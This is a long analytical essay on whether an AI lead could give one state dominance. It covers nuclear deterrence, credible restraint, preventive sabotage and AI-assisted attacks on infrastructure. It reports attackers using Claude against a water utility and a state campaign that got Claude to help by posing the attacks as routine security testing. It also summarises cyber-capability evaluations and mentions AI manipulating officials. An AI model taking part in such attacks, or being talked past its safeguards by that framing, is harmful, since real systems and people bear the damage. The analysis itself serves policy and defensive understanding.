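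One careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster by releasing AI that nobody can control. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of doing so. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one releases it in a given year is about 18 per cent. A dominant state that closed nine of the projects and ran the tenth with the same care would cut the yearly risk to 2 per cent. It would also have no competitor to justify taking shortcuts.

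The calculation assumes that the dominant state is as careful as the developers it shuts down. If its safety rules were wrong, no independent project would be left to discover the mistake, and nobody could force the state to correct it. The benefits would also begin only after one side had won. Until then, the prospect of a permanent winner would make the race more dangerous, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give.

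Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers not only a dominant state but also a democratic world government, or even a set of rules that everyone follows, with effective means of enforcement. His argument therefore supports worldwide enforcement, and it favours American or Chinese dominance only if treaties and inspections cannot provide that enforcement.

### Beijing's version

The Chinese government presents AI as something to share and says that no country should dominate it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that keep other countries from developing AI. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a potential international public good and called for helping poorer countries with computing power, networks and training. The plan also supported open-source AI and gave the United Nations a central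 role. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same time, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

The open-weight models that Chinese firms have already released are close to a public good. Beijing cannot take back copies that people have downloaded, so an open release is more reliable than a promise of cloud access. But neither document requires anyone to release the next model. China has gained users and influence by giving models away while it was behind, and a Chinese government with the best AI in the world would have more reason to keep it to itself.

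The two offers also come with different conditions for other governments. Amodei's coalition would exclude states that use AI for repression. The Chinese initiative stresses respect for national sovereignty, which appeals to many governments that dislike foreign conditions. The initiative would also leave them free to use the technology against their own citizens. American Global Strategies fears that Chinese exports will tie developing countries to Chinese standards, so even aid without written conditions could give Beijing influence later.

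### Whether the leader could bind itself

Foreign governments have good reason to doubt any promise the leading state makes before it becomes too strong to challenge. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to share their work on the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could credibly make a more limited promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, even if it could easily do so. They aim to keep rivals from starting a war to prevent American dominance. They do not ask how to make the United States share its gains or refrain from milder forms of coercion.

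They see two difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The leaders who make the promise may also leave office before it has to be kept, or may be changed by power if they stay.

A simple game shows which kinds of promise could work. Let V be what an aggressive American government would gain by dominating its rival, and m the loss it accepts to show restraint. If it loses m only when it breaks its promise, it gets V − m by attacking and nothing by holding back, so it will keep the promise only if m is at least as large as V. For example, if V is 100 and the loss from a ruined reputation is 30, the government still gains 70 by attacking.

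Spending money in advance does not reassure the rival. A government that has already paid m gets V − m by attacking and −m by holding back, so attacking is better by V however much it has spent. An aggressive government would be willing to pay to look peaceful while it waited. A large enough penalty for attacking can reassure the rival without showing whether the government is aggressive, because even an aggressive government would then do better by keeping its word.

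Patell and Guest consider ten main measures. The United States could start on seven of them soon, and Patell and Guest think none of the seven would be enough alone, though several together might be. The last three in the table are more speculative.

| Measure | What the United States would do | How far it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Give regular assurances and stress shared interests | Very little alone, because talk is cheap; it could help in negotiating stronger measures |
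| Model specifications | Write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Weakly, because anyone with the model's parameters can cheaply undo the training |
| Limits in hardware | Use chips that prevent AI from having certain dangerous capabilities | Possibly strongly, but the technology may take several years and general research could still produce weapons |
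| Appointments | Choose military and political leaders with a record of restraint | Weakly, because people change and leave |
| Rules for government use | Audit the removal of safeguards and limit access to unrestricted models | Slightly, by adding delay and embarrassment |
| Oversight of secret weapons | End waivers that let the Pentagon inform only a few members of Congress | Modestly, and the change might alarm rivals by hinting at new weapons |
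| War powers | Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Modestly, if the law also covers covert and automated attacks |
| Escrow | Place valuable assets with a third party, which keeps them if the United States attacks | Strongly only if the assets are valuable enough and the United States cannot seize them back |
| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | Strongly if rivals can verify them and they make up enough of the arsenal |
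| Automatic degradation | Set up key military or financial systems to lock or fail after an American first strike | Strongly if the trigger is reliable and no replacement systems exist |

The wording of a law could decide whether it worked. A 2014 American bill defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-run attack, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The president can also limit reports of some covert actions to eight leaders of Congress, and Patell and Guest suggest tightening that exception.

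Escrow is the most interesting of the speculative measures because the deposit could be chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips, so the United States would have to strike both countries at the same time to avoid losing them. It would be hard to agree on the number of chips, since a deposit large enough to restrain an aggressive government might be more than any government would hand over.

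Active shields have to recognise a real attack, and both sides would have reasons to deceive them. The United States might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while a rival might hide one to keep them locked. A weapon that disabled itself on entering a rival's territory would need a simpler test, because it would only have to detect its own location. Automatic degradation has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm that shut down a country's military data centres would do far more damage than one that restored sanctions.

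These problems are most severe if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure, so weaker measures might be enough. Suppose a rival considers subjection ten times as bad as a war now, and so would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of subjection. It puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 40 per cent, the chance that the United States would then gain one at 50 per cent, and the chance that the United States would use it at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these give a 12 per cent chance of subjection. If new safeguards lowered the last figure to 40 per cent, the chance of subjection would fall to 8 per cent and the rival would no longer have reason to attack.

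This kind of reassurance could prevent a war without making anyone share medicine, computing power or wealth. A country that wants those gains would be safer asking for things the leader cannot easily take back, such as model parameters, trained engineers and chips on its own soil. It would also need to get them early, while the leader still wants its cooperation.

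## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

A state that can still destroy the cities of the state leading in AI with nuclear weapons can refuse its demands. The strongest form of coercion, in which one state dictates to all the others, therefore depends on whether AI could remove that threat. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that the winner of an AI race will not rule the world if deterrence holds, and that if deterrence seems likely to fail, states will take great risks to preserve it.

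James Fearon defends deterrence in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Following Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it, and American pressure has not made it give up its weapons. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, North Korea's missiles would still be just as dangerous.

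Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. Kim Jong Un would probably risk more to stay in power than any foreign government would risk to remove him. Nuclear weapons offer less protection when less is at stake. Fearon accepts that better AI might help a state take marginal territory from a nuclear power, or any territory from a country without nuclear weapons.

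In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to defeat a second-strike force. An attacker could find and destroy all the weapons, shoot down any missiles that survive, or disable the systems leaders use to order a launch. The two, who wrote about the same routes in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, think all three would remain very difficult even with much better AI.

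### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar does not work through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean and locate every armed submarine at the same time.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Magnetic detectors can pick up the disturbance from a steel hull, for example, and radar satellites might see the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the main obstacle has been cost. He expects AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford a dense network of radar satellites, and satellites that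 scan the sea with lasers to a depth of 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow each submarine once a satellite had found it.

The company accounts that Pimpale cites suggest a smaller saving. At the rocket makers Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, the companies would still pay 31 to 51 per cent of their present costs, mostly for production. To cut total costs to a tenth of their present level, they would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper, citing a device for orienting satellites that can sell for over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

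Navies would also respond. They can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests using many underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where they can protect them and a foreign navy would struggle to plant sensors. Fearon repeats a suggestion that the two countries could even put submarines in Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, which no foreign warship can reach.

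But countermeasures can come late. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the Americans never tracked the submarines well enough for a disarming strike. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

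Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, and AI is better suited to finding these. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and parades in Beijing have provided plenty of pictures for training a model to recognise the trucks. The model would only need to narrow a truck's location to a small area, because an attacker could destroy everything in that area with nuclear weapons. Radar satellites could also detect the trucks at night and through cloud.

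A state that hides its missiles on trucks can cheaply make them harder to find. It can hang netting over roads, drive the trucks faster between hiding places, and build decoys that look and move like real ones. In a crisis, it could shoot down satellites to open gaps in the coverage. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining the sensor data well enough may be beyond any computer, however intelligent, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

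### How complete a strike would have to be

Suppose a rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. On average two weapons survive, and about a third of the time at least three do. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each one.

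No government could be confident that it had reached that figure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate was low enough, it would need about 12,000 realistic trials without a miss, and it could not run them against the rival's real submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but would not make success certain enough to justify the risk.

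The damage an attacker could suffer after missing a target depends on which weapons survive. A truck might carry one missile, while a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Glaser estimates in *The End of MAD* that tens or low hundreds of nuclear weapons could destroy a society, so a single submarine might be enough.

Experts disagree about whether a strike has to be this complete to be useful. Most academic theorists of deterrence think destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. American policy has long aimed at limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A president who believed a nuclear war was about to start anyway might accept a strike that left the enemy with two warheads. A president seems much less likely to accept such a strike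 to win a trade dispute, and a rival seems much less likely to believe the threat.

### Missile defence

An imperfect missile defence could still be useful after a first strike. In the example above, suppose each of the 200 weapons is a missile with a single warhead, and the defence stops 90 per cent of those that survive to launch. Each then has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving the strike and getting through, so the chance that none gets through is about 82 per cent. If the defence stops 99 per cent, that chance rises to 98 per cent. The best argument that an AI leader could disarm a nuclear rival relies on combining attack and defence in this way. The combination works much less well if a submarine survives, since a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 200 warheads has only a 13 per cent chance of stopping them all.

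Present missile defences are far from able to defeat nuclear deterrence. A missile travelling between Russia or China and the United States takes less than 30 minutes and moves at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says that American officials are discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and that it might stop North Korea's arsenal but would not stop Russia's.

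Pimpale thinks AI could make intercepting a missile cheaper than building one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI brings the interceptor down to $100,000, the defender can afford to build more. It might place tens of thousands of them in orbit, an idea the United States dropped because of the cost and has taken up again in its Golden Dome programme.

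Decoys could restore the attacker's advantage. If a $1 million missile releases ten cheap decoys that the defence cannot tell from the warhead, the defender needs 11 interceptors, which cost $1.1 million even at the new price of $100,000 each. AI might learn to recognise the decoys, but it would need reliable data about them, which rivals can hide or corrupt during missile tests. Most interceptors in low orbit are also out of range of any one launch site at any moment, because they constantly circle the Earth.

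A state that could no longer rely on ballistic missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo supposed to travel thousands of miles, partly because it fears American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leader's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. The leader's AI might detect such smuggling, but it would have to find every bomb.

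### Disabling command and control

An attacker could also leave the weapons intact and stop anyone from firing them. The 13 per cent figure assumes that each weapon survives or fails separately, but if all 200 depended on the same flawed software, they could fail together. Suppose a cyberattack has a 99 per cent chance of disabling all of them and a 1 per cent chance of disabling none. On average, two weapons still remain usable, but the chance that none does rises from 13 to 99 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the attacker faces the whole arsenal. Even a cyberattack with a 50 per cent chance of disabling everything would raise the overall chance of success to about 57 per cent, if the attacker could fall back on the ordinary strike when the cyberattack failed.

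Nuclear states try to prevent this by ensuring that their systems do not share flaws. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, from satellites that detect the heat of a launch to airborne command posts. States use different software and radio frequencies for different links, and keep some parts free of digital technology. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

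Even successfully cutting off a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which can bypass the normal chain of command after a strike on the leadership.

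A cyberattack on a nuclear command network also has practical problems. The attacker needs access that lasts until the day of the attack, and a rival that discovers the intrusion could mistake it for the start of a war. The attacker cannot test its software on the real network, so it has to rely on a model of a system it only partly understands. Fearon adds that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. States can also disconnect more of the network and use printed code tables to confirm orders.

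Experts are still least certain about this route. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and says vulnerabilities almost certainly exist. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over early-warning systems outright, but thinks AI able to find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could help an attacker confuse or delay them. A delay of a few minutes could matter. Silo-based missiles can be launched faster than any other part of a nuclear force, but only if someone gives the order before the incoming warheads arrive, and missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

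### Whether rivals could adapt in time

Most of these countermeasures take months or years, so deterrence depends largely on whether AI improves faster than rivals can respond. Winter-Levy thinks very fast improvement could create dangerous periods in which a rival's force was exposed. A rival would see the leader launching thousands of satellites or interceptors and have time to react, but it might not notice if the leader became much better at interpreting data it already collected or developed software for breaking into command networks. Software advances therefore offer the best chance of a disarming strike, because they are quick and hard to see.

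A secret advantage is of little use for coercion, because a rival that does not know its submarines are exposed has no reason to give in. The leading state could prove its ability by sending the rival a map of every submarine's position, but the rival would then move them, look for the weakness and perhaps put its missiles on alert. A surprise attack would be easier than bargaining, but the leading state's president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, trusting that a computer had located all the rival's nuclear forces. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

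Any confident judgement about superintelligence could be wrong. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon agrees that nobody can rule out AI that brainwashes generals, but he doubts that it is useful to plan around unlimited powers. He starts from what no AI could do, such as predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss.

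The leader might also get around nuclear deterrence without defeating it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state that uses persuasion to manipulate the people who would order retaliation, or takes power from its rival in steps too small to justify a nuclear war. The rival might lose a market, then an ally, then control of its communications. Governments have to make their limits clear in advance to prevent such gradual losses, and they may not recognise the important step when it comes.

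### Sabotage and preventive war

A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have the strongest reason to act before that happened. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a system of deterrence on this incentive, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might first spy on it and secretly tamper with the training of its models, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try.

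Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this kind of deterrence already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would trigger each response, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections. The scheme depends on rivals being frightened enough to act. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts from the premise that China expects to lose its place as a great power, or its Communist government, if the United States alone has superintelligence.

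A major objection is that nobody may know when to act. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior American officials still refused to believe it had happened. The Modern War Institute essay argues that no comparable sign is likely to reveal that another country's AI has begun to improve itself. Under this scheme a state threatens to respond to a research project whose danger is a matter of opinion, rather than to an unmistakable attack, as in ordinary nuclear deterrence.

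Pimpale points out that sabotage also has to come early, because bombing a data centre does little good once the leader has trained its best models and copied them elsewhere. But early on, governments will have little evidence that superintelligence is possible, and Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss it as science fiction. By the time the evidence convinces them, sabotage may no longer work.

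Nuclear deterrence also protects the leader's data centres. The United States and China would each hesitate to bomb the territory of a nuclear power over a project that looked harmless. A covert attack would be safer because the victim might not know whom to punish, but it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone could stop a large AI programme. If Fearon is right that even superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear state, rivals have less reason to risk an attack.

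Experts therefore differ widely over how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely, and Burdette and colleagues at RAND among those who think it least likely. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that an attack is likely, but note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a state could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, into a war.

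The leader might attack too, to keep its rivals from catching up. In another chapter of the RAND volume, Karl Mueller describes three ways a country can avoid being the target of a preventive attack. It can protect or hide its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rivals something, such as shared technology, that makes peace more attractive. Hiding the facilities may make rivals more suspicious, which can undermine such an offer.

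### The fear of a first strike

A false belief that a rival has a first-strike capability could cause a war. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about a rival's AI matters more for stability than what it can do. Those beliefs may be poorly informed. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as a sign of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. A model from an American company could therefore alarm Beijing even if the Pentagon had no plans to use it.

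Suppose a country with 300 missiles believes that a surprise attack would leave it with three. If its radar shows incoming missiles, its leaders have a few minutes to choose between firing all 300 and risking the loss of almost all of them. If they expected 150 to survive, they could wait to find out whether the warning was false. Exaggerated fears about a rival's AI could therefore make a false alarm far more dangerous, even if the rival had no new weapon and did not intend to attack.

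Some measures that protect nuclear weapons from a first strike create other dangers. Missile trucks that drive faster are more likely to have accidents. Submarines that communicate less are harder to find but also harder to call back. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers launch without further orders, or automate the decision. In 2022 North Korea said that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack put its nuclear command system in danger.

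A conventional war could raise the same fears. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-guided attacks on nuclear-related sites could provoke a nuclear response, and reports that India attacked such sites during its 2025 war with Pakistan. It also says that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to check their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, and to be cautious about publicly claiming that they must be first to build an AI wonder weapon.

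## Whether an AI lead would let a state disable a rival's infrastructure

A state that cannot disarm a nuclear rival might still be able to shut off the rival's electricity and water. These systems have far less protection than nuclear forces. Private companies and local councils run many of them on old software, and a power grid can't be hidden at sea like a missile submarine. AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, but an attacker who breaks into a utility's network still has much more to do before they can cut off the power.

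### The stages of an attack

To disable infrastructure for more than a few hours, an attacker has to do four things:

1. Gain access to the network, through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee.
2. Stay inside it, unnoticed, until the day of the attack, which may be years away.
3. Understand the physical process well enough to know which changes would do harm.
4. Cause lasting damage that engineers cannot quickly bypass or repair.

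AI helps most with gaining access to systems, because finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it are programming tasks. A model can try thousands of ideas and get immediate feedback on which ones work. AI helps less with staying hidden, because a single mistake can alert the defenders and end the operation.

AI can supply part of the knowledge of the physical process. Models have learned about pumps and power grids from textbooks, but every plant has its own layout, settings and repair history, and little of this is on the internet. An attacker usually has to steal the plant's documents first, though AI can then work through them much faster than a person could. Testing is harder for AI to replace. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first.

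AI helps an attacker least in causing lasting damage. Protective devices, some of which use no software, disconnect overloaded equipment, and staff can often run pumps and switches by hand. To keep a large city without power for months, an attacker would probably have to destroy many large transformers, which can take years to replace.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) contrasts two attacks on Israel. In one, hackers who understood the machinery, and whom investigators linked to the Iranian state, destroyed a food producer's refrigeration compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the other, someone without that knowledge wrote malware to sabotage water plants, but its sabotage function was almost empty and a programming error made it delete itself.

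Help Net Security argues that AI is starting to supply this knowledge, and its main evidence comes from Monterrey in Mexico. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the city's water utility and used Claude to explore it. According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the industrial systems, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them. Claude then tried to guess the password and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further, and concludes that current models offer no new capability specific to industrial systems. Monterrey is therefore weak evidence that AI can supply the missing knowledge, because an attacker who knows which server leads to the pumps still has to learn how to damage them.

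A test by the security company Frenos covered more of the third stage. The company gave ten AI models information about simulated water and power systems and asked them for attack plans. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three commercial models produced workable plans about 90 per cent of the time, while the best open-weight model did so 36 per cent of the time. But some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos sells security services, and because it did not name the models, outsiders cannot easily check its figures.

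The later stages of an attack limit what AI can add. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting into a given utility, then a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden, a 30 per cent chance of understanding the process and a 20 per cent chance of causing lasting damage. Its overall chance of success is 0.6 per cent. If AI raises only the chance of getting in, to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to just 2.4 per cent. Against 500 utilities, however, the attacker would succeed 12 times on average instead of three. AI also makes it practical to attack all 500 at once, whereas a human team would have to choose a few.

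### Capability tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a simulated office network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

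Progress since then has been fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it on average.

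AISI also tests models on Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulation of an industrial control system. No model had completed it by April, but in May a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. The earlier failures showed little about whether AI can manipulate industrial equipment, because the models never reached it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the controls. The later successes show that a model can get through one small simulated plant, which is much simpler than a national grid.

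Both simulations are easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI said in May that it was adding active defenders, but it had listed no results from such a test among its posts by 26 October. Attempts are cheap, however. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a state could afford many thousands of failed attempts if they did not expose the state.

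On 1 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had received. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to take full control from an ordinary user account. These results show a serious ability to gain access to computers, but OpenAI reported no test on a power station or waterworks.

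The security firm Irregular later tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which suggests that it uses "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does.

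Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. It scored 52 per cent on Irregular's evasion tasks, against 51 per cent for Sol, although it scored 100 per cent on the same suite's network attack and exploitation tasks. The suite has only 22 tasks, so the evasion figure is rough. The results still fit the view that AI is improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden.

### What states have done

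The best-known blackouts caused by hacking happened in Ukraine, and the Russian hackers behind them did not use advanced AI. On 23 December 2015, after at least six months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies, they switched off substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. A year later, a more automated attack on one large substation cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for a little over an hour. Security researchers later concluded that the attackers had also tried and failed to damage equipment.

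Ukraine recovered quickly because its engineers could still run the grid without computers. A more automated country with fewer trained staff in the field might take longer. Even so, Russia had months of preparation and some of the world's most experienced hackers, and it caused two outages that each ended the same day.

China has concentrated on gaining access to rivals' infrastructure. In February 2024 American security agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It mostly used stolen accounts and administrative tools already on the victims' computers, so it left little malware. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied this. The case shows that a state can stay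 hidden for years without AI, but nobody knows how much physical damage the group could have done.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers got Claude to take part by presenting the attacks as routine security testing. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with humans stepping in only a few times for each target. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords. The campaign stole information but did not disrupt anything.

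Attacks on American infrastructure increased in 2026, during the war with Iran. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes a July attack, with signs of Iranian involvement, on the controls of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. It also reports a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies about AI-written malware aimed at industrial controllers used in energy, water and farming. The agencies had not identified the attackers.

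In December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers probably linked to China had breached American government systems, including sensitive networks used by the FBI and CIA. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* says the hackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released for defenders that summer. Artex mostly tries publicly known flaws that organisations have not yet fixed. A state can carry out this kind of attack without the world's best AI if the victim is slow to update its systems.

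No confirmed case of a state using a frontier model to disable infrastructure appears to have become public by then. A state may still have done so, because governments and companies often keep attacks secret and investigators cannot always tell which tools an attacker used.

### The defenders' head start

A company that builds a powerful hacking model can let defenders use it first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* says the American government planned at the time to use this window to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar models. The article calls Glasswing a strong start but raises the concern that AI firms with shareholders to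 satisfy will not pay for enough of this work. It also notes that the government's June cut-off of Anthropic's newest models took tools away from defenders.

After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix that does not break other software, and every owner has to install it. An episode in October 2026 involving PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, showed how long these steps can take.

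PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024, but had not seen how anyone could exploit it. On 30 July 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif began examining the language with OpenAI's tools. Within 12 days they had found a way to take control of a server without a password, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The fix required major changes to PHP and was not ready until 21 October, ten weeks after the discovery.

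Attackers responded to the disclosure within hours. The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* reports that Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* adds that working examples of the attack were already circulating on the day of the fix.

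Many owners could not simply install the update. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions its maintainers no longer supported. The organisation that maintains PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Other owners took their sites offline until they could update them. Britain shut down 32 government services, though LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'* quotes the prime minister's office saying that no large critical service for the public was affected.

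It is unclear how much harm the attackers did. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reports in *WIRED* and the *Guardian*, says the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack, while Amazon's security team said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly. About nine hours before the announcement, Cloudflare had switched on protection for its customers, including those who paid nothing. A few large companies can therefore protect many websites whose owners have done nothing, at least against attacks the companies know about.

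A state could disrupt a rival slightly just by forcing it to update its software in a hurry, because rushed updates can break systems. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says that large companies used to test each update thoroughly to avoid breaking anything. Now that an attack may arrive within hours or days, he says, they have to weigh the damage from a bad update against the damage from a break-in. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi noted a rise in computer failures that the organisations concerned mostly blamed on rushed updates or on AI overloading their systems.

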